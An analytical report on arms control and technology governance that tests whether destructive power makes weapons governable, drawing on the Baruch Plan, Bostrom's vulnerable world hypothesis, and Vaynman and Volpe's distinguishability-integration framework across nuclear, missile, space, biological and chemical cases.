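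The consultants did not think that inspectors could do the job alone. Peaceful and military work on atomic energy follow much the same course, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. One type of uranium plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as check the instruments. The consultants thought this work would be too dreary to attract the able people it required.

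They proposed banning national governments and private firms from the activity itself. A new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's uranium and run the refineries and the plants that made explosive material. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for. It is much easier to spot a mine that should not exist than to prove that a lawful mine is supplying a secret weapons programme. The Department of Energy credits Oppenheimer with the idea of starting control at the mine.

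The authority would have a monopoly on three dangerous steps: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and working on the weapons themselves. Governments and companies could do most other things under licence, including medical research with radioactive tracers and running small research reactors. They could also run some power stations on "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a complex plant could remove the additive, and estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The public had doubts about this part of the plan. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had to call its leading scientists together within weeks to consider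 how much safety denaturing provided.

Scarce uranium gave the plan's authority something to own, but someone still had to create the authority. The consultants also argued only about atomic energy. Their argument would show that destructive power makes technologies controllable in general only if other highly destructive technologies had similar bottlenecks, which they did not claim. They wrote that if scientists could soon obtain atomic energy from clay or iron, protection would be "vastly more difficult". They also warned that although the enrichment plants of their day were huge and used enormous amounts of power, this was "not a law of nature".

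### The failure of the Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new atomic energy commission, presented a revised version of the plan there in June 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. The motive for control has probably never been stronger. The bomb had destroyed two cities less than a year earlier, and the only country that had it was proposing international ownership. The bomb also required a scarce material, which was an excellent bottleneck for control. If fear and a scarce material were enough to make a technology governable, the plan should have succeeded.

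Barnard and colleagues had already identified much of the difficulty when they wrote that atomic energy's importance to military power gave other nations an "overwhelming" incentive to develop their own. The bomb's destructiveness therefore gave every government reason to want both international control and a bomb of its own. The third premise of the motive argument fails here because destructive power makes a weapon more useful to its owner as well as more frightening to its owner's enemies.

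The order of concessions made the problem worse. In the covering letter to the consultants' report, Acheson's committee explained that international authority would begin with raw materials, move on to industrial plants and reach the weapons last. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but the plan did not say when, and the committee left that decision to the American government. The consultants also wanted the United States to remain relatively secure if the scheme collapsed. These terms were prudent for Washington, but a rival would have had to give up its mines without knowing when the American bombs would go. Baruch's version differed from the consultants', but it is easy to see why a government that distrusted the United States would rather build its own bomb.

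The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the war. Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the two superpowers' arsenals eventually reached 70,000 warheads. He notes that most of the scientists who had worked on the American bomb favoured proposals like Baruch's, but by then they had little say in the decision.

The motive argument describes a tendency, so one failure cannot refute it. A supporter could point out that the bomb's destructiveness led to a detailed plan for international control within eight months of Hiroshima, and that states eventually agreed on a nonproliferation treaty. Perhaps the danger in 1946 was not great enough to bring about international control. Only one country had the bomb, it had only a few, and a war that would destroy both sides was still a forecast.

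This is probably the best reply, and Bostrom considers a version of it. He grants that a higher risk of nuclear war might have produced the will to remove it, but he calls this "rather shaky ground" on which to rest the fate of civilisation. During the Cold War both sides accepted that they might be annihilated, though scrapping most of their weapons could have greatly reduced the danger. Disarmament would also have saved a great deal of money. He estimates that the world has spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms. Yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

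Bostrom adds that a more dangerous technology might have other features that make agreement harder. He imagines a world in which each superpower could easily track the other's missile submarines and one nuclear explosion could destroy weapons over a much wider area. The side that struck first would survive fairly well, and the other would be destroyed. In a crisis, both governments would be more frightened than they were in the real Cold War, and their fear would give them a reason to attack.

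Even governments that want an agreement may take decades to reach one, and a state that has agreed may change its mind while another is still being persuaded. By the time a danger is obvious enough to frighten everyone, there may be too little time to negotiate. The motive argument is therefore a poor reason to wait for a disaster, even if disasters make governments more willing to act. It is more plausible as a claim about which dangers governments discuss than about which they manage to control.

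### "Easy nukes" and the vulnerability argument

The bottleneck argument has a different weakness because it depends on a fact about one technology. Bostrom illustrates this with his "easy nukes" scenario. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had also discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government would then have to close physics departments or confiscate the world's glass to restrict the weapon.

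Szilard could also hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without explaining the danger, and every explanation would have spread the secret further. This is also a problem for the motive argument, because making a danger visible may be both the best way to win support for controls and the quickest way to teach people how to cause it.

Nuclear weapons are expensive for reasons other than the energy they release. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, shows this using the price of electricity. A one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is almost 4 million joules and costs roughly 5 cents wholesale, so the same energy would cost about $50,000. Modern bombs cost even less per kiloton. Nielsen uses a Brookings estimate of $4.9 million, in 1996 dollars, for an American hydrogen bomb with a yield of up to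 1.2 megatons, which comes to about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. The wartime project that produced the first bombs cost over $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Most of the difficulty lay in finding out how to build a bomb and producing the material for it, and neither results from how many people a bomb can kill.

The later history of nuclear weapons supports this. The American Castle Bravo test of 1954 released about a thousand times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, but this increase in power did not make uranium any scarcer, so the bottleneck stayed roughly the same.

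In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg, a former colleague of Bostrom's, also calls it luck that nuclear weapons have such a bottleneck. After reviewing attempts to ban technologies ranging from margarine to human cloning, he concludes that bans can work when the necessary infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, or when few people want the technology. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in small places that are hard to monitor, and destructive power is not among his conditions for either outcome.

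Even so, supporters of the bottleneck argument can reasonably reply that terrible weapons have usually required large organisations, even if this is not a law of nature. Sandberg himself gave some evidence for this in a 2018 comment, reproduced in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that weapons' scores on Dupuy's lethality index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle scored about the same per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed big support teams. This pattern may hold for weapons that armies manufacture, but it may not hold for germs, which the index leaves out. People who hope to govern AI through the supply of advanced chips likewise need evidence about chips, because the history of uranium cannot show whether their bottleneck will last.

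The "easy nukes" story also introduces Bostrom's own argument:

1. Some possible technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a fairly small number of people could devastate civilisation with it.
2. In any large population, a few people would use it even at great cost to themselves.
3. States cannot reliably stop every such person, and no global body can reliably make every state try.
4. So if such a technology arrives while these conditions last, the devastation of civilisation is extremely likely.

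Bostrom calls the people in the second premise the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that they are more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. His "semi-anarchic default condition" is the state of the world today, in which preventive policing and global governance are limited and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

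Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities like these. Even without fanatics, states might have strong incentives to strike first, millions of people might each contribute a little to a common disaster such as much more severe global warming, or scientists might cause a catastrophe by accident. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

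The effect of destructive power on governability is clearest when the difficulty of an attack stays the same. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who work for a year to produce one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Well-funded terrorists would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions, one successful group would be enough to bring down civilisation, and he thinks this would probably happen within a few years. Preventing it would take far more effective policing than the bomb required.

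Bostrom concludes that a general defence would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officials to investigate. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not recommend the system all things considered, and he acknowledges that it could help a tyrant.

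His conclusion holds only if institutions stay as they are. A technology that would destroy a world with weak policing might be manageable in one with much stronger policing, even though its destructive power is the same in both. The vulnerability argument therefore does not show that destructive power alone decides how governable a technology is, but it does give people who worry about destructive power a reason to care a great deal about institutions.

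### How much prevention a technology requires

The motive and vulnerability arguments can both be partly right, because they concern different quantities. The following model, original to this report, illustrates this. Suppose that *N* people or groups can carry out an attack with some technology, and that a fraction *q* of them would try in any given year. Each successful attack does harm *D*, and society will tolerate a yearly loss of *L*.

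With no prevention at all, the expected loss each year is *NqD*. If controls prevent a share *p* of the attacks, the expected loss falls to (1 − *p*)*NqD*. Keeping it at or below *L* requires:

*p ≥ 1 − L/(NqD)*

Suppose that ten attackers would try each year, so that *Nq* is 10, and that society tolerates 1,000 deaths a year.

| Deaths per attack | Share of attacks that controls must prevent | Successful attacks that society can tolerate |
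|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | Ten a year |
| 1,000 | 90% | One a year |
| 10,000 | 99% | One every ten years |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | One every thousand years |

Raising the required reliability from 90 to 99.99 per cent means that controls can fail only one-thousandth as often. Destructive power therefore determines how much control a technology needs, but not how much is available.

The motive argument is about how much control is available. Frightened governments may spend more, accept more intrusive inspections and punish offenders more severely. But fear makes a deadlier technology as governable as a milder one only if it improves control as fast as the danger grows. If an attack becomes a thousand times deadlier, governments must reduce the failure rate a thousandfold to keep expected losses the same. They might sometimes manage this, but the motive argument does not show that they will.

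A bottleneck helps by reducing the number of capable actors. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, but the material is so scarce that attackers try only once a century instead of ten times a year. The share of attacks that controls must prevent falls from 99.99 to 90 per cent, the same as for an attack that kills a thousand people when ten attackers try each year. Ease of use has the opposite effect because it increases the number of capable actors, and a tenfold increase in actors raises the requirement as much as a tenfold increase in deaths per attack.

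Changing people's minds would not help much. If half of the ten attackers gave up, controls would still have to prevent 99.98 per cent of the million-death attacks. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from uncertainty about how destructive a future technology might be. The possibilities range over several orders of magnitude, so halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

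The model assumes that would-be attackers act independently, which fits scattered terrorists better than two superpowers watching each other. It also holds the fraction who would attack fixed, although fewer people may be willing to use more destructive weapons. Bostrom expects that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than now engage in malicious hacking. And few governments would regard a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths as equivalent to the certainty of a thousand. Accounting for these complications would change the percentages, but the model would still estimate only how much control is needed, without showing whether anyone can supply it.

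### Objections to the vulnerability argument

The economist Robin Hanson admires Bostrom's work but doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, aircraft or computers, as many people in the technology industry believe. He also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Sandberg had also found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

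This is a fair objection to anyone who claims that the trend already exists, but Bostrom's hypothesis is about technologies that nobody has invented yet, and a flat trend cannot rule out a sudden jump. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off, even though he had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about explosives. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire, and might conclude from records of past fires that they were safe. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could make a little oxygen and a strong spark and set the planet's surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example does not need to be exact to show how a long record of safety could mislead people.

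Hanson's other main complaint is about method. He fears that unlikely but extreme scenarios make bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. People can invent extreme scenarios that favour less governance as easily as ones that favour more, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He thinks Bostrom looked harder for new benefits of stronger governance than for new dangers. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them well known, though he mentions that a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone replace it.

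The best defense of Bostrom is that he offers one reason for stronger governance, not a final verdict. He also suggests starting with much milder measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and stricter checks on buyers of biotechnology supplies. Hanson's complaint still applies to anyone who treats "easy nukes" as a sufficient case for mass surveillance. It does not affect the narrower claim at issue here, that governments need more reliable controls when attacks are easier and more destructive.

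Nielsen says that for most of his life he implicitly believed what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, that civilisation is extremely unlikely to develop capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable. He now takes Bostrom's alternative, the vulnerable world hypothesis, seriously enough to doubt whether open, aggressive scientific research should continue for ever. But he points out that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all possible technologies, far more than anyone could ever explore. Even inventing a cheap means of destroying the world would not show that the disaster was nearly inevitable.

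Nielsen himself replies that a hypothesis can become more or less plausible without a decisive test. Fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons show that nature can contain dangers that people did not suspect. This is reasonable, but it supports only modest belief. Policymakers would do better to ask about a particular technology, since they can at least gather evidence on how many people could use it and how much harm its users could do.

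His most important point for ranking technologies is that destructive power is "not purely intrinsic". Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. The firefighters and building laws are institutions, and they reduce the harm each fire does as well as the number of fires. A ranking of technologies by destructive power is therefore partly a ranking of how well societies have already prepared for them. Analysts can still compare technologies in a particular society at a particular time, as the Office of Technology Assessment did when it assumed an unprotected population.

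## What arms control shows when destructive power stays the same

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on limits for long-range missiles in 1964 but succeeded in 1972. A single missile could destroy a city in both years, so destructive power cannot explain the change. Such comparisons are the best available test of whether destructive power determines which weapons states can govern, because destructive power stays roughly constant while other factors vary.

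In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the missiles themselves had changed in a way that made cheating easier to spot. They classify weapons by how much they resemble civilian technology and how widely armed forces and industry use them. Their theory builds on an earlier account of why states so rarely limit arms.

### Why states refuse inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could in principle agree on the same balance of power without that spending. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it. However, inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how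 to attack it.

Coe and Vaynman model two states. One could secretly build a new weapon. The other watches for signs of this and offers concessions in return for restraint, which it withdraws if it catches the first state cheating. Ignoring the discount on future benefits, the first state has no reason to cheat if:

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the other side can offer for compliance, which comes from what both save by avoiding an arms race or a war. *G* is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side of the formula is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is the expected gain.

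Suppose, for illustration, that *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 0.2, *S* is 2 and *G* is 10. The other side must then notice at least a third of unsuccessful efforts. If the weapon becomes twice as valuable to its owner, so that *G* is 20, the other side must notice 89 per cent of them. But if *S* also doubles, because the conflict that the deal prevents would be twice as harmful, the figure is only 39 per cent. A deadlier weapon is therefore much harder to limit if it mainly makes its owner stronger, but only slightly harder if it makes conflict worse for everyone to the same degree. The motive argument depends on the second case, and the failure of the Baruch Plan looks more like the first.

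In the model, enough monitoring can always deter cheating. If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, rivals could reach a deal however valuable the weapon was. But access can also give the inspecting state a military advantage. Beyond a certain level of access, that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement, so the other state will not allow that much. A deal that relies on inspections is therefore possible only if catching cheating requires less access than would make the inspected state unsafe.

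Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had nothing left to hide but feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies could not tell from outside whether the programmes had stopped. They had missed much of Iraq's earlier work, which came to light only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. This uncertainty contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

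Similarly, between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers had more success limiting battleships, since spies could follow their construction without inspectors.

These cases support the idea that inspections can be too revealing, but Iraq was afraid because the inspecting side wanted to bring down its government, which had little to do with the physical features of its weapons. Coe and Vaynman accept that the same inspection does more harm to a secretive state than to one with a free press and civilian-owned factories. Finding out how much depends on technology requires comparing weapons.

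### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so the dual-use label is little help in predicting whether states can limit a technology. Vaynman and Volpe use two features instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. Warships have heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lack, and shipyards build them differently. But sarin is a clear, colourless, odourless liquid, like the common industrial chemical ethylene glycol. When distinguishability is low, states need more access to detect cheating.

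Vaynman and Volpe adapt the idea of integration from economists' work on general-purpose technologies, and judge it by how many uses a technology has in armed forces and the civilian economy and by the cost of each additional unit. High integration makes it more dangerous to give inspectors access. For example, inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to look for armed drones could learn how many military drones of all kinds the country might build in a war, and could steal commercial secrets about power systems. Inspecting technologies with low integration, which Vaynman and Volpe call niche, exposes much less.

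The two features give four combinations:

| Technology | Main obstacle | Predicted prospects for arms control | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable and niche | Little | Best | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, spacecraft before 1970 |
| Indistinguishable and niche | Detecting cheating | Modest, with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology and long-range rockets before 1970 |
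| Distinguishable and integrated | Protecting other secrets | Modest, with spying or restricted inspections | 16, including warships, aircraft, artillery and machine guns |
| Indistinguishable and integrated | Both | Worst | 5: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, spacecraft since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone", and expect artificial intelligence to belong there too.

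Their study covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or as vehicles for weapons, since the start of the industrial revolution. They split some technologies into separate periods because their features changed, which produced 29 cases. To avoid missing any technology that states had limited, they checked the list against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out electricity, semiconductors and other technologies that are not weapons in themselves. Most of these would have fallen into the dead zone, and no treaty limits them, but that is because states had little to gain from limiting them. Including them would have made the theory look better than it deserved.

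### What the 29 cases show

States agreed on limits in both the distinguishable and the niche cases. They agreed on almost no limits in the dead zone. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection regime.

States reached agreements in three of the six indistinguishable but niche cases: nuclear technology, chemical technology and early biotechnology. They reached none on early missiles, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which covered early biotechnology, dealt with the detection problem by banning only the use of biological weapons, which other states could see more easily than a stockpile. Vaynman and Volpe count the firearms and hypersonic cases as neutral, because states had other reasons not to want limits on those technologies.

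Many of the sixteen distinguishable and integrated cases produced some limit, and in eight of them states relied on their own intelligence gathering. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without using inspectors. Where states allowed inspections, they restricted them. The Korean armistice confined inspectors to designated ports of entry, and a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go.

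This last group is a weak test of the theory, because few real treaties seem likely to have counted against it. The theory predicts "modest" prospects, and either spying or restricted inspections would confirm it. Even the highly intrusive inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles count in its favour, because the two sides agreed to end them after a set period.

The bigger difficulty for this report is that Vaynman and Volpe did not classify technologies by destructive power, and their groups differ in it. In the two cases with the best prospects, states limited the missiles that carry nuclear weapons and banned nuclear weapons from orbit. Drones, motor vehicles and cyber weapons generally kill far fewer people, and states failed to limit them. Someone who thinks fear leads to agreement could therefore explain the top and bottom of the table without mentioning inspections.

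That explanation fits the other cases less well. States limited battleships, artillery and machine guns, all far less deadly than a biological weapon could be, but they still have no inspectors for biological laboratories. However, separating the effect of destructive power from the effect of distinguishability requires looking more closely at particular weapons, not only at the totals.

### Missiles before and after the silo

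In January 1964 the United States proposed that the superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. At the time it was hard to tell a missile programme from a space programme. The rocket that launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 was a modified missile that had entered service as a weapon two months earlier. By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but it reported that the space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities.

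The United States proposed to solve this with inspections. Each country would have had to declare the factories that made its missiles and space rockets, announce every launch and let foreign observers examine the rocket beforehand. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

Over the following years, space launchers became larger to lift heavier loads, and they stood on well-known pads for days before a launch. Missiles moved into hardened silos at remote sites, where crews could fire them at short notice. According to a 1971 American estimate, the two were easy to tell apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced limits on missiles that each side checked through its own intelligence gathering.

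The missiles had not become less deadly in the meantime, and governments had probably not become more afraid of them. The United States proposed the freeze only fifteen months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which scholars often cite as a motive for the SALT agreements. If fear had been enough, an agreement would have been more likely in 1964 than in 1972.

Better satellites are a more serious rival explanation. Coe and Vaynman gave this explanation in their earlier article, which presents SALT as a case where states had become better at watching each other without permission. Vaynman and Volpe reply that satellites had already found the launch sites by 1962, and that confidence in the 1971 estimate was based on differences between the rockets. Jane Vaynman co-wrote both studies, and the two explanations may be compatible. A silo only helps with verification if someone can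 photograph it, and Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that satellites made the differences increasingly visible.

The freeze also had problems that no change in the missiles could have solved. The Soviet Union was behind and expected to catch up, so it had a good reason to reject a freeze even with perfect verification. American officials worried that inspections would reveal secrets about their own warheads, and privately decided that inspecting some of the factories was not in the national interest. They might have backed out of their own proposal.

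By the 1970s the two sides were roughly equal, which made limits more attractive to both. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration sought an advantage, as well as disarmament and stability, when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. If so, the treaty partly reflected what the United States thought it could win.

Distinguishability is therefore a good explanation of why the superpowers could do without inspectors in the 1970s, but a weaker one of why they wanted an agreement. The comparison still counts against destructive power as the deciding factor, because all the rival explanations also appeal to something other than destructive power.

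### Bombs in orbit and anti-satellite weapons

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. It has no inspections, because American officials believed their own intelligence would detect any serious violation. The same confidence had helped them accept a ban on nuclear tests in space in 1963. They could usually tell a Soviet satellite's purpose from its orbit and radio signals. Early spy satellites, for example, tended to fly over the poles, so the whole Earth passed beneath them as it turned.

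This became much harder in the 1970s. New spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock with one another, and a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses were also starting to depend on satellites for many more purposes, so inspections would have exposed more secrets. These changes moved space technology from the best group in Vaynman and Volpe's table to the worst.

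Efforts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 (when the United States rejected Soviet proposals) and 1987–89. The records of these talks are the best direct evidence for the theory. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, since spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections of American spacecraft might compromise military secrets and interfere with civilian work.

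Bad relations between the superpowers cannot easily explain why they reached agreements on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons, though some historians blame the failure on the end of détente, the period of better relations in the 1970s. The first talks on anti-satellite weapons had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same two governments signed the second SALT agreement on missiles in June of that year. In the late 1980s they again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons while accepting very detailed inspections of missiles.

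However, the space case does not hold destructive power constant. A nuclear bomb in orbit could destroy a city, while an anti-satellite weapon destroys a satellite. People who think fear leads to agreement could say that the superpowers banned the more frightening weapon, as they would expect.

Another explanation for the 1967 treaty is that neither side had much use for bombs in orbit. American officials thought ballistic missiles delivered warheads more effectively and more cheaply, so they saw little reason for either country to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, *G* was small. Anti-satellite weapons were more tempting because they threatened satellites that the other side's forces increasingly relied on. The space talks are strong evidence that problems with verification can block an agreement, but they provide little evidence about whether destructive power matters.

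### The same missiles under worse politics

Distinguishability was not enough to make missile agreements last when the politics changed, even though the technology stayed the same. Silos still look nothing like the pads from which the United States and Russia launch satellites. Yet the treaty on intermediate-range missiles is gone, along with the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and in 2023 Russia suspended the transparency arrangements of New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, dates that decision to a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

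Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that solving the technical problem of verification helps only if both sides are willing to make a deal. Vaynman has since turned to political explanations in a 2026 book. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, the book argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for example after a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

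Politics can also overcome a severe verification problem. After the First World War, the victors sent inspectors into Germany, where many of some 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods. Inspectors found it hard to tell which kind a factory was making, and one company, Rheinmetall, made artillery while claiming to develop railway equipment. Germany had to accept repeated surprise visits because it had lost the war. The difficulty of telling civilian from military production made the inspections more intrusive and less effective, but did not prevent them.

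Vaynman and Volpe claim that technology has an effect when all else is equal and expressly deny that it determines the outcome, so none of this contradicts them. But it does limit how well their table can predict which weapons states will govern, because the table describes how difficult verification would be, and governments decide whether an agreement is worth that difficulty.

### Nuclear plants and biological laboratories

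Nuclear and biological weapons are the most useful pair for testing whether destructive power determines governability, since the Office of Technology Assessment found that their potential death tolls were similar. In both fields, weapons work is also hard to distinguish from peaceful work. According to a 1963 American estimate, the early stages of making plutonium for bombs were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program", and offensive biological research is just as hard to tell from vaccine work. On this evidence both technologies need intrusive inspections, but only nuclear plants have them.

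Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to integration. Nuclear technology has few uses beyond electricity, explosives and radioactive isotopes, and its sites are usually separate from other military and industrial work. A nuclear inspector therefore learns little about the rest of a country's defences. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned only nuclear secrets. They also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

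Inspections for biological weapons would have reached much further. Few military units handled these weapons, but inspectors would also have had to examine defensive research, which an enemy could use to plan an attack, and commercial laboratories, which held trade secrets. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the diplomats who drafted the 1972 convention deliberately left out verification. They knew that the Soviet Union would not accept on-site inspections, and that effective ones would have to be extremely intrusive because biotechnology was spreading through science and industry. An attempt to add a verification system failed in the early 2000s for similar reasons, and biotechnology companies opposed it.

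The theory explains the later failure to add inspections better than it explains their omission from the original convention. Vaynman and Volpe date biotechnology's high civilian integration from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But they say the important development was genetic engineering, which took off commercially after a new technique appeared in 1973, the year after the convention opened for signature. American regulators did not approve the first genetically engineered drug until 1982. The pharmaceutical industry was already large in 1972, but it did not yet have the secrets that make inspections so hard to accept today.

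The United States also had a simpler reason not to insist on inspections. It had decided that biological weapons were of little military use and was giving up its own, so it assumed that the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating. That view also partly explains why the convention, of which the United States was a main sponsor, was easy to sign. But the Soviet Union valued the weapons more highly and ran a secret programme, which shows how heavily the decision not to insist on inspections relied on the American estimate.

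Chemical weapons are the most awkward case for the theory because Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. But they put chemicals in the niche group, where they expect inspections to be possible, and biotechnology in the dead zone, where they do not. They decided by looking at whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in each set of negotiations. That is a reasonable way to understand the history, but it makes the classification depend partly on the events it is supposed to explain.

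The choice of group for a single technology also visibly affects the results, because there are so few cases and biotechnology, rockets and spacecraft each appear twice. If chemicals belonged in the dead zone, one of its six cases would have one of the most intrusive inspection systems in arms control. If biotechnology belonged in the niche group instead, the dead zone would have no agreements, but the niche group would contain a major treaty without the inspections that the theory predicts.

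Biotechnology companies had much more to lose from inspections than chemical companies did. By the 1990s chemical manufacturing was a mature business with relatively few secrets that a competitor could use. Negotiators also agreed on "managed access", which let a company lock away data and cover sensitive equipment before inspectors came in. Many governments had long inspected chemical plants because of the danger to workers, neighbours and the environment, so companies knew how to deal with inspectors. They also helped to write the rules that protected their secrets. Biotechnology companies, however, depended on active research that they wanted to keep from competitors.

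## The view that institutions make technologies controllable

The chemical companies' familiarity with inspectors had little to do with chemistry. People who emphasise institutions generalise from cases like this. They argue that even if a technology's physical features stay the same, it becomes more governable as people build inspectorates, norms, laws and professional practices around it, and less governable as these decay.

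The view that institutions make technologies controllable is partly true by definition, since a technology without any rules cannot be governable. It is only interesting as a claim about causes. If states would have held back anyway, a treaty did not cause their restraint. The modest version of the view is that institutions make a real difference, and the ambitious version is that they matter more than the technology's own features.

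### How institutions could restrain a technology

Supporters can point to five mechanisms. The most familiar is monitoring, which deters cheating by raising the chance of getting caught.

Monitoring is of little use unless the parties agree in advance on what counts as a breach and how much doubt they will tolerate. Without this shared standard of compliance, each government judges the same evidence for itself, and a suspicious government can always ask for more evidence.

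Stigma makes a weapon shameful, so governments hide that they use it or never seriously consider using it. Stigma works without inspectors and can affect states that have signed no treaty.

Institutions can reward states for forgoing nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers access to civilian nuclear energy, and alliances offer protection. In June 1963, American intelligence agencies expected West Germany to limit itself to peaceful nuclear work for the next few years. But according to the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), German interest in a bomb would rise if West Germany began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend it.

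Rosner notes that models of effective governance presume that someone can identify and punish those who break the rules. Investigators can sometimes trace radioactive material to its origin, but he thinks tracing is much harder in biology and may be practically impossible for information technology. Enforcement therefore depends partly on the technology, even though people have to do the punishing.

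### The nuclear forecasts of 1963

At a news conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) records that he then raised the possible number to 25. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. People who credit the nuclear treaty often start from this gap between forecast and outcome.

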